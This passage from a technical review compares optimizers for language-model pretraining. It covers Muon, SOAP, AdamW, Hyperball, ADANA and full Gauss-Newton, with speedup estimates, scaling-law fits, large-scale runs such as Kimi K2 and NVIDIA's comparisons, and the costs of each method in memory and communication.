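The idea starts from the layers that normalise signals inside a transformer. Because of them, doubling every weight in a matrix barely changes the model's output. The direction of the matrix matters much more than its size, and training speed depends on the angle by which each step turns it. Updates tend to make the matrix larger, which reduces that angle, while weight decay makes it smaller. In a simplified model where the gradients are pure noise, the two effects balance, and AdamW then turns the matrix at each step by an angle of about

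√(2ηλ(1 − β₁) / (1 + (1 − ηλ)β₁))

The angle depends on η and λ only through their product. It is about 0.4 degrees when β₁ = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.0004. As a check, the Stanford group trained one model with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2 and another with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly identical, although some of the weight matrices in the second model were about twice as large.

Hyperball sets the angle directly. It keeps each weight matrix at its initial size R and gives every update a fixed length:

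W ← R × normalise(W − ηR × normalise(u))

Here u can come from any optimizer, and "normalise" scales a matrix to length 1. These matrices don't require weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across models with 4 to 512 layers, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's speedup with Hyperball grew from about 1.2× in the shortest runs to 1.3× in the longest, while with weight decay it again stayed near 1.1×. Using Hyperball instead of weight decay therefore recovered much of the missing speedup without changing how Muon computes the direction of its updates.

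Part of that gain comes from Hyperball, which also improves Adam. In a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the fewest steps, AdamW took 5,625 steps and Muon with weight decay took 3,325, a ratio of 1.69. With Hyperball, Adam took 4,875 steps and Muon still took 3,325, which lowers the ratio to 1.47. Comparing ordinary AdamW to Muon with Hyperball therefore overstates the benefit of Muon's matrix update.

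Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested whether Hyperball does anything beyond changing the step size. They recorded the angle by which Hyperball rotated each matrix at every step, then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate to produce the same angles. This reproduced at least part of Hyperball's typical pattern, a slow start followed by a stronger finish. They conclude that Hyperball acts mainly as a hidden learning rate schedule and still needs careful scheduling. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget training run that uses Muon with Hyperball, also attributes the difference from ordinary Muon to the effective learning rate.

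If Xiao and colleagues are right, well-chosen settings could give ordinary Muon most of Hyperball's gain. That fits Qiu and colleagues' account, although 1.2–1.3× is below their 1.4×.

### Separating model size from data

Predictions for larger models usually rest on a fitted formula. Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters by fitting each optimizer separately. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* shows that separate fits are fragile, using more than 250 runs on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. In the model-size term of the usual loss formula, A/N^α, the estimate of A for AdamW was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. A larger A and a larger α nearly cancel out, so very different formulas can match the same runs but diverge outside the range of those runs.

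The paper's alternative uses the same A, B, E, α and β for every optimizer, taken from AdamW's runs, and adds two factors for each rival:

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E

A ρ_N of 1.1 means the optimizer performs as if the model had 10% more parameters, and a ρ_D of 1.4 means it performs as if there were 40% more training text. When ρ_N is 1, ρ_D equals the token speedup. The table gives results for two model families, which differ in both design and training text.

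| Optimizer | ρ_N, Llama | ρ_D, Llama | ρ_N, OLMo | ρ_D, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.73 | 0.95 | 1.99 |
| Shampoo | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| SOAP | 0.98 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 2.57 |

All the values of ρ_N are close to 1, so these optimizers mainly make better use of data. The values of ρ_D differ a lot between the two families, which suggests that no single speedup figure for Muon holds for all models. These values may also be too high, because AdamW's best weight decay and warm-up change with scale, but the researchers retuned only the learning rate at each size and kept the other settings from the 50-million-parameter model.

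The shared formula, fitted to models below one billion parameters, predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate fits. With ρ_N near 1, the formula assumes almost the same speedup at every size, so this result supports a constant speedup. The evidence is weak, though, because the test covers only a small increase in size and the shared formula matches the measured losses less closely than the separate fits do.

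Token speedups did not carry over fully to training time. When measured in wall-clock time instead of tokens, SOAP's data factor for the OLMo models fell from 2.57 to 1.44. Muon's fell from 2.08 to 1.01, although its ρ_N rose to 1.22. These values depend heavily on the hardware and code.

### Longer training

A speedup that holds as models grow could still shrink as training lengthens. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) trained models with 51 million parameters at up to 256 times the Chinchilla ratio, 124 million at up to 32 times, and 253 million at up to 8 times. They searched for the best learning rate for every optimizer, model size and training length. Qiu is also an author of the 2025 study.

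Measured in tokens, Muon was 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as AdamW and SOAP was 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with no clear trend over most of the range. SOAP may gain more in very long runs, since it reached about 1.9 times AdamW's speed on the smallest model at 128 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The best settings changed considerably with training length. Linear learning rate decay worked best at the Chinchilla ratio, while cosine decay worked better at 8 and 32 times that ratio. AdamW worked best when its running average of squared gradients had a memory of about 20 steps in the shortest runs and 1,280 steps at 128 times the Chinchilla ratio. Muon and SOAP kept roughly constant leads over AdamW even after Everett and Qiu tuned the memory of all three optimizers at each length.

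ADANA, a different kind of optimizer introduced by Ferbach and colleagues, improved relative to others as runs grew longer. It is related to Adam, but its momentum draws on more and more past gradients as training proceeds. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.9 always draws on roughly the last ten. A longer history can pick up weak but persistent signals that matter late in training, but it may also include outdated gradients. Everett and Qiu therefore shorten this history again as the learning rate approaches zero, which improved ADANA's results in long runs.

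The number of tokens AdamW needed to match ADANA grew as ADANA's token count raised to a power between 1.15 and 1.20, so each doubling of the training length increased ADANA's speedup over AdamW by 11–15%. A theory based on a simplified model had predicted a power of 1.15. ADANA started behind Muon, needing about 1.6 to 1.7 times as many tokens at twice the Chinchilla ratio, but it overtook Muon in the longest runs and came close to SOAP.

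ADANA's advantage may depend on batch size. In one test, ADANA began losing efficiency at smaller batch sizes than AdamW did. None of the models had more than 253 million parameters, so the study provides much more evidence about training length than about model size.

### Extrapolating to 100 billion parameters

A simple calculation shows how much the disagreement matters. Stanford's rounded speedups for Muon are 1.4× at 130 million parameters, 1.3× at 300 million and 520 million, and 1.1× at 1.2 billion. If the lead over AdamW shrinks as a power of model size but never becomes negative, the best fit on logarithmic axes is

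speedup = 1 + 0.142 × N^(−0.59)

with N in billions of parameters. Applying the power law to the whole speedup instead gives 1.155 × N^(−0.10), which can fall below 1. The table compares both with a constant 1.4×. Its third row repeats the first fit after replacing the 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters with 1.25×, the middle of the range for Muon with Hyperball.

| Assumption | 1.2 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
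|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speedup | 1.40× | 1.40× | 1.40× |
| Shrinking lead | 1.13× | 1.04× | 1.01× |
| Shrinking lead, with 1.25× at 1.2 billion | 1.25× | 1.16× | 1.10× |
| Shrinking speedup | 1.13× | 0.91× | 0.72× |

At the Chinchilla ratio, AdamW would train a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. Muon would reach the same loss after 1.43 trillion tokens if its speedup stayed constant, and after 1.98 trillion if its lead shrank as in the second row. Under the last row's assumption, Muon would need almost 2.8 trillion tokens, nearly 40% more than AdamW.

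The Stanford models span only a ninefold range of sizes, and 100 billion parameters is more than 80 times the largest. Changing the single point most likely to reflect poor settings raises the prediction from 1.01× to 1.10×. The rows with steeper declines are therefore the least credible. But the constant 1.4× comes from one group's runs over a sevenfold range of sizes, and a decline too gradual to detect in that range could still remove much of the speedup by 100 billion parameters.

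## Muon and SOAP in large training runs

Muon became known through a 2024 contest in which hobbyists and researchers competed to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. By July 2025, Moonshot AI had used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Developers seldom train a model that large twice just to compare optimizers, so large runs provide better evidence on whether Muon and SOAP are stable and affordable at scale than on how much they speed up training.

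### Moonshot's claim of a twofold speedup

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, reported that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a speedup of 1.9×. They trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters at slightly more than the Chinchilla ratio and fitted a curve to each optimizer's losses:

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)
Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

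The curves give realistic losses if C is in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Setting the two losses equal gives the speedup at any budget:

C_AdamW / C_Muon = 2.09 × C_Muon^(−0.037)

Moonshot's curves imply that Muon's speedup declines slowly with scale, from 2.2× for the smallest model to 2.0× for the largest. Extending the curves to Kimi K2's training compute, about 8,500 times that of the largest experiment, gives 1.4×. Because the published exponents are rounded, that estimate could be anywhere from about 1.2× to 1.7× from rounding alone.

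The AdamW baseline is also questionable, because its learning rates were well below the best ones in Wen and colleagues' runs. Liu and colleagues tuned the settings for AdamW, then reused them for Muon without tuning it separately. The low learning rates may therefore have hurt both optimizers, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Muon could reuse the settings because Liu and colleagues matched the size of its updates to AdamW's. A typical entry of UVᵀ in an m × n layer is 1/√max(m, n), so they multiplied the update by 0.2 × √max(m, n) to bring a typical entry to 0.2. They also added weight decay, because without it Muon's weights and layer outputs grew too large for 16-bit numbers to represent precisely.

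Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, was trained with Muon. A second version used AdamW with otherwise identical settings. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher on ten of eleven tests. The exception was BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, where it scored 43.2% and the AdamW version 45.3%. Muon's largest gain was on the coding test HumanEval, with 37.2% compared to 29.3% for AdamW. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were nearly equal, at 60.4% with Muon and 60.2% with AdamW.

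This is one of the few direct comparisons on a model of that size, but the scores come from about a fifth of the way through a 5.7-trillion-token schedule, when the learning rate was still high. Optimizer rankings can change as the rate falls, so the final gap could have been larger or smaller.

Muon did not help with fine-tuning models that other developers had already trained. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with Muon, it scored 85.8% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 89.8% when they used Adam. More generally, they observed that models do worse when the optimizer changes between pretraining and fine-tuning. A developer whose existing models were trained with AdamW therefore gains little from switching to Muon until it trains a new model from scratch.

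### Kimi K2 and MuonClip

Scaling up Muon exposed a new problem with very large attention logits, which make training unstable. A logit is a score that helps determine how much one token in a transformer draws on another. To compute it, an attention head turns one token into a query vector q and the other into a key vector k, then takes q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial of ordinary Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, in which the largest logits quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot saw logits grow like this more often with Muon than with AdamW.

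A common remedy is to normalise queries and keys, but Kimi K2's memory-saving form of attention never computes the full keys when the model is in use. Moonshot instead introduced QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights themselves. After each step, it compares the largest logit of every head, S, with a threshold τ. If S is above τ, it computes

γ = τ/S

and multiplies the head's query and key weights by √γ each. Since a logit is a product of a query and a key, the largest one shrinks by a factor of γ. With τ = 100 and a largest logit of 400, for example, γ is 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the logit falls to 100. Heads below the threshold stay as they are. Kimi K2's version differs slightly for the part of the key that all heads share, which it leaves alone.

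MuonClip combines Muon with weight decay, matched update sizes and QK-Clip. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million tokens, or about 230,000 steps, without a loss spike. The largest attention logits soon hit the cap of 100, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of the run. The run shows that Muon can be stable in a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. It does not give a new speedup estimate, because Moonshot chose Muon based on the earlier Moonlight experiments.

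### Which developers use Muon

Several other developers of openly available models have adopted Muon. Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5 in 2025. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, which had trained V3 with AdamW, lists Muon among the main innovations of V4 and credits it with faster convergence and better stability. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives V4's release date as 23 April 2026.

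OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how they train their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have switched from AdamW. In a 2026 survey, Ranganath still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for most language-model training.

Muon's adoption is indirect evidence of a speedup. Several teams with a lot of money at stake judged it worth the engineering work, presumably after private tests. But they may have copied one another, and Muon's lower memory use would be a reason to switch even if the speedup were small.

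### NVIDIA's comparison at up to 72 billion parameters

NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* covers much larger models than earlier public comparisons had used. They include a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion (3 billion active per token) and 72 billion (8 billion active). The models were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, with a standard batch size of 25 million tokens.

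To avoid a separate search for each optimizer, NVIDIA used Moonshot's method of matching update sizes. SOAP needs no adjustment, because rotating a matrix of updates does not change its overall size. All three optimizers then used the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1. This takes less compute than a full sweep but is less fair, since the best learning rate for AdamW may not suit Muon even when their updates are equally large. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, Muon's best learning rate shifted as models became wider, even with Moonshot's rule. NVIDIA's results therefore compare particular recipes, and Muon or SOAP might do better with more tuning.

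NVIDIA was mainly interested in large batches, which let more chips work on the same run. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens, but only 40,000 with batches of 75 million. Mixture-of-experts models make such batches less extreme than they look, because each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens. If a model sends every token to k of its N experts, the average batch per expert is

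B × k/N

In the 72-billion-parameter model, which sends each token to 6 of 512 experts, a batch of 25 million tokens gives each expert about 295,000. The layers that all tokens share still process the whole batch, so a large batch strains those layers rather than the experts.

The researchers raised the learning rate η in proportion to the square root of the batch size B. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient by B, so the random part of each update has a variance proportional to η²/B. Doubling the batch and multiplying η by 1.41 keeps this variance the same. Their largest-batch runs with the 30- and 72-billion-parameter Nemotron models also started with batches of only 2 million tokens and doubled them in stages.

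With these methods, Muon worked well with large batches. When the 72-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, Muon with batches of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with batches of 25 million, in half as many steps. That could save a lot of calendar time for a developer with enough chips. The saving in compute is smaller, and the study doesn't convert its differences in loss into a speedup. In separate tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon and SOAP also trained stably with batches of 100 million tokens.

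The evidence that AdamW fails at such large batch sizes is weaker. It comes from two runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, one with batches of 25 million tokens and one with batches of 50 million, and the larger batch did worse. The researchers did not retune AdamW's β₁, β₂ or ε. Doubling the batch doubles the number of tokens that AdamW's running averages cover, so the old values may not have suited the larger batch. Everett and Qiu found that the best span for these averages varied widely with the length of training.

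Smaller studies, however, support the same conclusion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* found that Muon stays data-efficient far beyond the critical batch size, where adding examples to each batch helps AdamW little. In *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on a fixed number of tokens. When they raised the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens, AdamW's loss rose from 3.370 to 3.956, while the loss of their simplified version of SOAP rose only from 3.309 to 3.364. AdamW's increase is so large that unsuitable settings may explain part of it.

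### Mixed results on tests of ability

NVIDIA also tested its finished models. The table shows the scores in percent, with batch sizes in tokens. "Coding", "Mathematics" and "Common sense" are averages of several tests.

| Model and optimizer | Batch | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Coding | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
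| 30 billion, Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.8 | 56.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion, Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion, AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
| 72 billion, Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

At the same batch size, Muon matched or beat AdamW in every column on the 30-billion-parameter model, although AdamW won some of the individual coding tests. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon was well ahead in coding but well behind in mathematics, scoring 75.6% on Math 500 and 86.0% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% and 87.9% for AdamW. By contrast, Moonshot had found that Muon helped its Moonlight model most with mathematics and code.

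Chance may explain much of the disagreement. When NVIDIA trained the 72-billion-parameter model with Muon again, changing only the number format from 16 to 8 bits, the average mathematics score rose from 80.8% to 83.2%, almost as much as AdamW's lead. Single runs cannot distinguish an optimizer's effect on mathematics from variation of that size. The 72-billion-parameter runs also used different batch sizes, so they do not isolate the optimizer's effect.

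### SOAP's instability and its repair

SOAP initially did much worse than Muon in NVIDIA's large-batch runs. The standard code updates SOAP's eigenvectors only about every ten steps and computes them without the current gradient, so SOAP rotates each new gradient using directions based on older ones. Early in a large-batch run, the gradients change too quickly for the old directions to stay accurate. The size of the gradient began to oscillate, and spikes in the loss followed. A model with 621 million parameters recovered, but the 8-billion-parameter model diverged.

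Refreshing the eigenvectors at every step did not eliminate the spikes on its own. They disappeared only when the researchers also included the current gradient, and SOAP's loss was then about the same as Muon's.

They made training more stable still with a different way of accumulating L and R, which they took from an optimizer called KL-Shampoo. Standard SOAP averages GGᵀ and GᵀG. The new version averages

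G R⁻¹ Gᵀ and Gᵀ L⁻¹ G

so each matrix takes account of the other. If the gradient's singular values are Σ, the eigenvalues of GGᵀ are Σ². In the new version, the eigenvalues Λ settle where Λ = Σ²/Λ, which gives Λ = Σ. A gradient whose largest singular value is 1,000 times its smallest then produces matrices with a ratio of 1,000 instead of a million, which reduces rounding errors.

This version, KL-SOAP, slightly outperformed Muon for most of training on a 30-billion-parameter model. A version of Muon that computes UVᵀ exactly did too, which suggests that Muon's approximation may account for some of the gap. NVIDIA's researchers recommend KL-SOAP over Muon when memory is not a constraint.

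### Memory and time per step

Muon adds little time in large runs. NVIDIA measured training speed for Kimi K2's design on 256 of its GB300 chips. With AdamW, each chip performed 1,051 trillion operations per second. With Muon, each performed 1,080 trillion, but 51 trillion went to Muon's arithmetic, leaving 1,029 trillion for the model. Training therefore slowed by about 2%. For a 30-billion-parameter model on eight chips, the slowdown was about 4%. These figures are close to the 1–3% that Liu and colleagues give for Moonshot's system. A 2% slowdown would only reduce a 1.1× token speedup to 1.08×.

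SOAP needs far more computing resources than Muon. Yu and colleagues compared the optimizers on a 760-million-parameter model, using one machine with eight H100 chips and batches of 0.5 million tokens. They also tested FOAM, their simplified version of SOAP. The memory figures cover only the matrices inside the network.

| Optimizer | Final loss | Optimizer memory | Time per step | Time to AdamW's final loss |
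|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 5.3 GiB | 1,449 ms | 10.55 hours |
| Muon | 2.806 | 2.6 GiB | 1,668 ms | 11.12 hours |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 23.7 GiB | 3,343 ms | 22.66 hours |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 11.9 GiB | 1,692 ms | 10.53 hours |

SOAP took 2.3 times as long per step as AdamW and used 4.5 times as much memory. For an m × n layer, SOAP stores 2mn + 2m² + 2n² numbers and AdamW stores 2mn. SOAP therefore stores three times as many numbers as AdamW for a square layer, and 5.25 times as many for a layer with one side four times as long as the other. The transformer in this comparison has both kinds of layer, and the mix gives a ratio of 4.5.

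The last column understates the newer optimizers' speedups, because they passed AdamW's final loss mid-run, while their learning rates were still relatively high. A rough alternative is to compare final losses, using the rule that 1% of loss is worth about 20% of compute. This gives token speedups of about 1.34× for Muon, 1.49× for SOAP and 1.44× for FOAM. Dividing these by each optimizer's time per step relative to AdamW's gives time speedups of about 1.16× for Muon, 1.23× for FOAM and 0.64× for SOAP, so SOAP is slower than AdamW by either method.

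To save time and memory, FOAM drops L and keeps only R, the matrix for a layer's inputs. It also stores row and column averages of the squared gradients instead of a separate value for every weight. On a 124-million-parameter model, dropping L raised the loss by less than 0.01, while dropping R raised it by almost 0.03. At 1.56 billion parameters, the largest size Yu and colleagues tried, FOAM's final loss was within 0.001 of SOAP's.

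SOAP's overhead should be smaller in runs like NVIDIA's, because its extra work depends on the number of steps, not tokens. Yu and colleagues refreshed the eigenvectors at most once every ten steps, while NVIDIA had to refresh them every step. But NVIDIA's batches were 50 times as large, so for a model of the same size it would refresh them a fifth as often per token.

### Dividing the work among chips

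Muon's overhead also depends on how the training software stores each matrix. In Moonshot's system, every chip keeps a slice of the momentum. If a chip holds only part of a matrix, it collects the rest from other chips, runs Muon's calculation on the whole matrix, and keeps its own part of the result. This adds at most 25% to the communication between chips. But every chip that holds part of the matrix repeats the whole calculation, so the overhead is low only if the software splits few matrices.

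*Dion* (2025) uses Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on batches of 16 million tokens, to illustrate the problem. In theory, Muon would have added only 0.5% to the training computation. But Meta divided each layer among 8 × 128 = 1,024 chips. If every chip repeated Muon's whole calculation, Muon would need about five times as much computation as the rest of training.

Moonshot avoided this partly through favourable circumstances, according to *Dion3* (2026). Its software happened to store the weights in long continuous blocks, which kept most matrices in one piece, but newer releases no longer use that layout. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small expert matrices, and Moonshot's way of assigning layers and experts to different chips already spread Muon's work across them. Both Dion papers propose alternatives to Muon with lower overhead, which gives their authors a reason to stress Muon's overhead.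 Still, NVIDIA's engineers had the same problem and wrote new software to get around it.

NVIDIA's solution gives each chip whole matrices. The software sorts the matrices by size and assigns them to the chips in turn, so each chip has a similar load. Each chip updates only its own matrices, so no calculation is repeated. The chips then exchange the new weights in stages while the model processes the next batch, which avoids most of the delay.

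Some layers are so large that developers also split them across chips for the model's own calculations. NVIDIA's software can compute Muon's exact update for these layers, but its SOAP implementation did not yet fully support them when NVIDIA's researchers compared the two optimizers. The researchers therefore had each chip treat its piece of a layer as a separate matrix for both optimizers, so their results don't show which would do better on whole matrices.

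## Full Gauss-Newton: how much existing optimizers leave unused

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon all approximate curvature because the exact matrix is far too large to store. To measure how much speed these approximations lose, Abreu and colleagues applied nearly exact curvature, regardless of the compute required, to language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters. In their experiments, published in October 2025, the larger model reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP. Kakade, one of the researchers, called the method an "oracle" for judging practical optimizers in a talk about this work, *Adam, Gauss–Newton, and What’s Left on the Table for Second-Order Preconditioning*.

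The 54 steps used very large batches. At more ordinary batch sizes, the method did about as well as SOAP, so the experiment is much better evidence about possible savings in sequential steps than in tokens or compute.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

A language model turns its weights θ and a text into a list of scores z, one for each possible next token, and the loss function turns those scores into a single number. The Hessian of the loss combines the curvature of both stages:

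H = JᵀH_zJ + Σₐ (∂L/∂zₐ)∇²zₐ

The Gauss-Newton matrix is G = JᵀH_zJ, where J is the Jacobian (how strongly each score depends on each weight) and H_z is the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. G keeps the curvature of the loss but drops the sum over a, which contains the model's own curvature, so it treats the model as a linear function of its weights. Because G has no negative curvature, the update θ − G⁻¹g starts in a direction that lowers the loss.

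A model with one weight shows how Newton's method and Gauss-Newton differ. Suppose the output is z = θ², the target is 1 and the loss is ½(z − 1)². At θ = 0.4, the loss is 0.35, the gradient is −0.672 and the Hessian is −1.04. Newton's method divides the gradient by the Hessian, which moves the weight the wrong way, to −0.25, and raises the loss to 0.44. Gauss-Newton divides the gradient by 4θ² = 0.64 instead, which moves the weight the right way, to 1.45. But this step is too long because Gauss-Newton treats z as linear in θ, and the loss rises to 0.61. Half the step gives θ = 0.925 and a loss of 0.01.

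There is separate evidence that dropping the model's curvature helps. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports that in language-model pretraining, a quadratic approximation with the full Hessian diverges at every learning rate because of persistent negative curvature, although the real run stays stable. *Error whitening* (Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues, 2026) offers another reason Gauss-Newton often beats Newton's method. Under ideal conditions, G cancels the distortion caused by how the weights represent the model, so all prediction errors shrink at the same relative rate. The paper's tests used small networks on tasks such as regression and physics problems.

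### Computing a step without the matrix

Abreu and colleagues never form G. They use the fact that θₜ − G⁻¹g is the lowest point of the quadratic

Q(θ) = L(θₜ) + g·(θ − θₜ) + ½(θ − θₜ)ᵀG(θ − θₜ)

and search for that point with an ordinary optimizer. Each step has three parts:

1. **Linearise:** Replace the model with its straight-line approximation around the current weights θₜ.
2. **Minimise:** Run Muon on Q for N inner steps. For the 150-million-parameter model, each inner step uses a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens. Muon needs only the slope of Q, which the software can compute from products of J with a vector.
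3. **Search along the line:** Move the real model towards the result. The software tries 100%, 71%, 50%, 35% and 25% of the distance and keeps whichever gives the lowest true loss.

All of this counts as one step, and its batch size is the total number of tokens used in the N inner steps. A batch of 240 million tokens therefore involves about 1,800 inner steps of Muon.

If N were 1, the method would be almost the same as ordinary Muon, because the slope of Q at θₜ is the true gradient. Increasing N tests how long training can continue on a frozen approximation of the model before it needs a new one.

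### Steps to a loss of 3.25

Abreu and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter model on C4, a web text dataset, until it reached a loss of 3.25. Every run began with the same short AdamW warm-up. They estimated that the batches were well above each optimizer's critical batch size. Token totals in the table are steps multiplied by batch size. Muon's figures are approximate because they are calculated from the reported 16× ratio.

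| Optimizer | Batch in tokens | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Layer-by-layer Gauss-Newton | 120 million | 78 | 9.4 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | about 35 billion |

Full Gauss-Newton took 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP (54 versus 292) and 16 times fewer than Muon. Abreu and colleagues name both optimizers in their abstract when they give the 5.4× figure, which suggests that it applies to both, but it applies only to SOAP.

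The 16× figure is also the less reliable of the two. Muon's settings came from runs on 3 billion tokens, or only 75 steps at a batch size of 40 million tokens. Abreu and colleagues reused them without further tuning for a run more than ten times as long. They did an extra search over learning rates for SOAP and Gauss-Newton, and the Gauss-Newton run was only about twice as long as the runs that supplied its settings. Everett and Qiu found that the best settings can change considerably with training length, so part of Muon's deficit may come from poorer tuning.

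SOAP may not be the strongest existing optimizer at these batch sizes either. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens and tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens. At two million, it ranked third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Abreu and colleagues did not test Shampoo, which might have needed fewer than 292 steps.

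### Which parts of the curvature matter

The layer-by-layer version ignores how layers interact. It linearises the model with respect to one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and finds that layer's best move. The software then combines the moves and searches along the line to choose how far to go. This search matters more than in the full method because moves found separately can overshoot when combined. If the output is the sum of two layers' contributions and is 1 too low, the method raises each contribution by 1, making the output 1 too high. Abreu and colleagues therefore allowed moves as short as 4% of the full combined move.

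Even so, this version took only 1.4 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton, and 3.7 times fewer than SOAP. Its true gap to full Gauss-Newton may be smaller, because it used half the batch size and inherited its settings from the full method. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon already treat each layer separately, so most of their shortfall in steps seems to come from how crudely they approximate curvature within a layer. This is encouraging for practical work because a single layer is much easier to handle than a whole network.

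Abreu and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the straight-line model but minimised the true loss function on it instead of a quadratic approximation of it. This made little difference, so a more elaborate approximation of the loss function is unlikely to help much.

### From steps to tokens and compute

The Gauss-Newton run used 13 billion tokens, 4.3 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for this model. AdamW could probably have reached the same loss of 3.25 with fewer tokens by using small batches. In separate runs on 3 billion tokens, AdamW reached 3.40 with batches of 1.2 million tokens. In the Stanford benchmark, training for eight times as long lowered AdamW's loss on a model of similar size by 0.27. At that rate, AdamW would need very roughly 8 to 10 billion tokens in total to reach 3.25, although this would take thousands of steps instead of Gauss-Newton's 54.

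The runs on 3 billion tokens show the same pattern. Gauss-Newton and SOAP performed about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens, and Gauss-Newton did better only with larger ones. With batches of 120 million tokens, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in about 20 steps, while AdamW stayed above 4.4. But 3.45 is still worse than the 3.40 AdamW reached with small batches. By the rule of thumb for small differences in loss, this gap of 0.05 corresponds to about 30% of compute.

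Gradient noise helps explain why better curvature information matters so little with small batches. Dividing the gradient by the curvature lengthens steps in flat directions, which also amplifies the noise there. In the valley with curvatures of 100 and 1, plain gradient descent works best with a learning rate of about 0.02, while a full Newton step multiplies the gradient along the flat direction by 1. Noise in that direction therefore has about 50 times as much effect per step, and averaging it back down would take a batch about 2,500 times as large. Dang and colleagues proved that this noise can make Newton's method worse than SGD. They constructed problems with two weights on which well-tuned SGD beats well-tuned Newton when each step uses a single example, but loses when one step uses all the data.

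The experiment's design also limits how much progress Gauss-Newton can make per token. Its inner solver is Muon, run on approximations of the model with batches of 131,000 tokens. Abreu and colleagues reason that the same Muon would do at least as well on the real model and the true loss, so they treat small-batch Muon as the best result their method could achieve. This expectation is sensible but unproven. If it holds, full Gauss-Newton as they implemented it cannot need fewer tokens than small-batch Muon, which is an existing optimizer.

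The method also did not save calendar time. A run of 54 outer steps contains about 99,000 inner steps, which have to run one after another. Abreu and colleagues say their implementation is roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training, but the hardware times they list differ by much more. With existing optimizers, runs of the 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens took 6 to 20 hours on one H100. With Gauss-Newton, they took one to three days on four H100s, or 4 to 12 GPU-days instead of less than one. To save time as well as steps, someone would have to compute a similar update quickly and in parallel.

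Suppose someone managed this, at no extra cost per token. The value of the result would still depend on the batch size. By the formula for the critical batch size, the number of steps is

S = S_min + E_min/B

The table below assumes that the new optimizer divides SOAP's minimum number of steps, S_min, by 5.4 and leaves its minimum amount of data, E_min, unchanged. The similar results with small batches roughly support the assumption about E_min. The last two columns give the tokens needed as multiples of E_min.

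| Batch size relative to SOAP's critical size | Speedup over SOAP at the same batch size | Tokens, SOAP | Tokens, new optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 1.08× | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 1× | 1.7× | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10× | 3.9× | 11 | 2.9 |
| Far above | approaches 5.4× | very many | very many |

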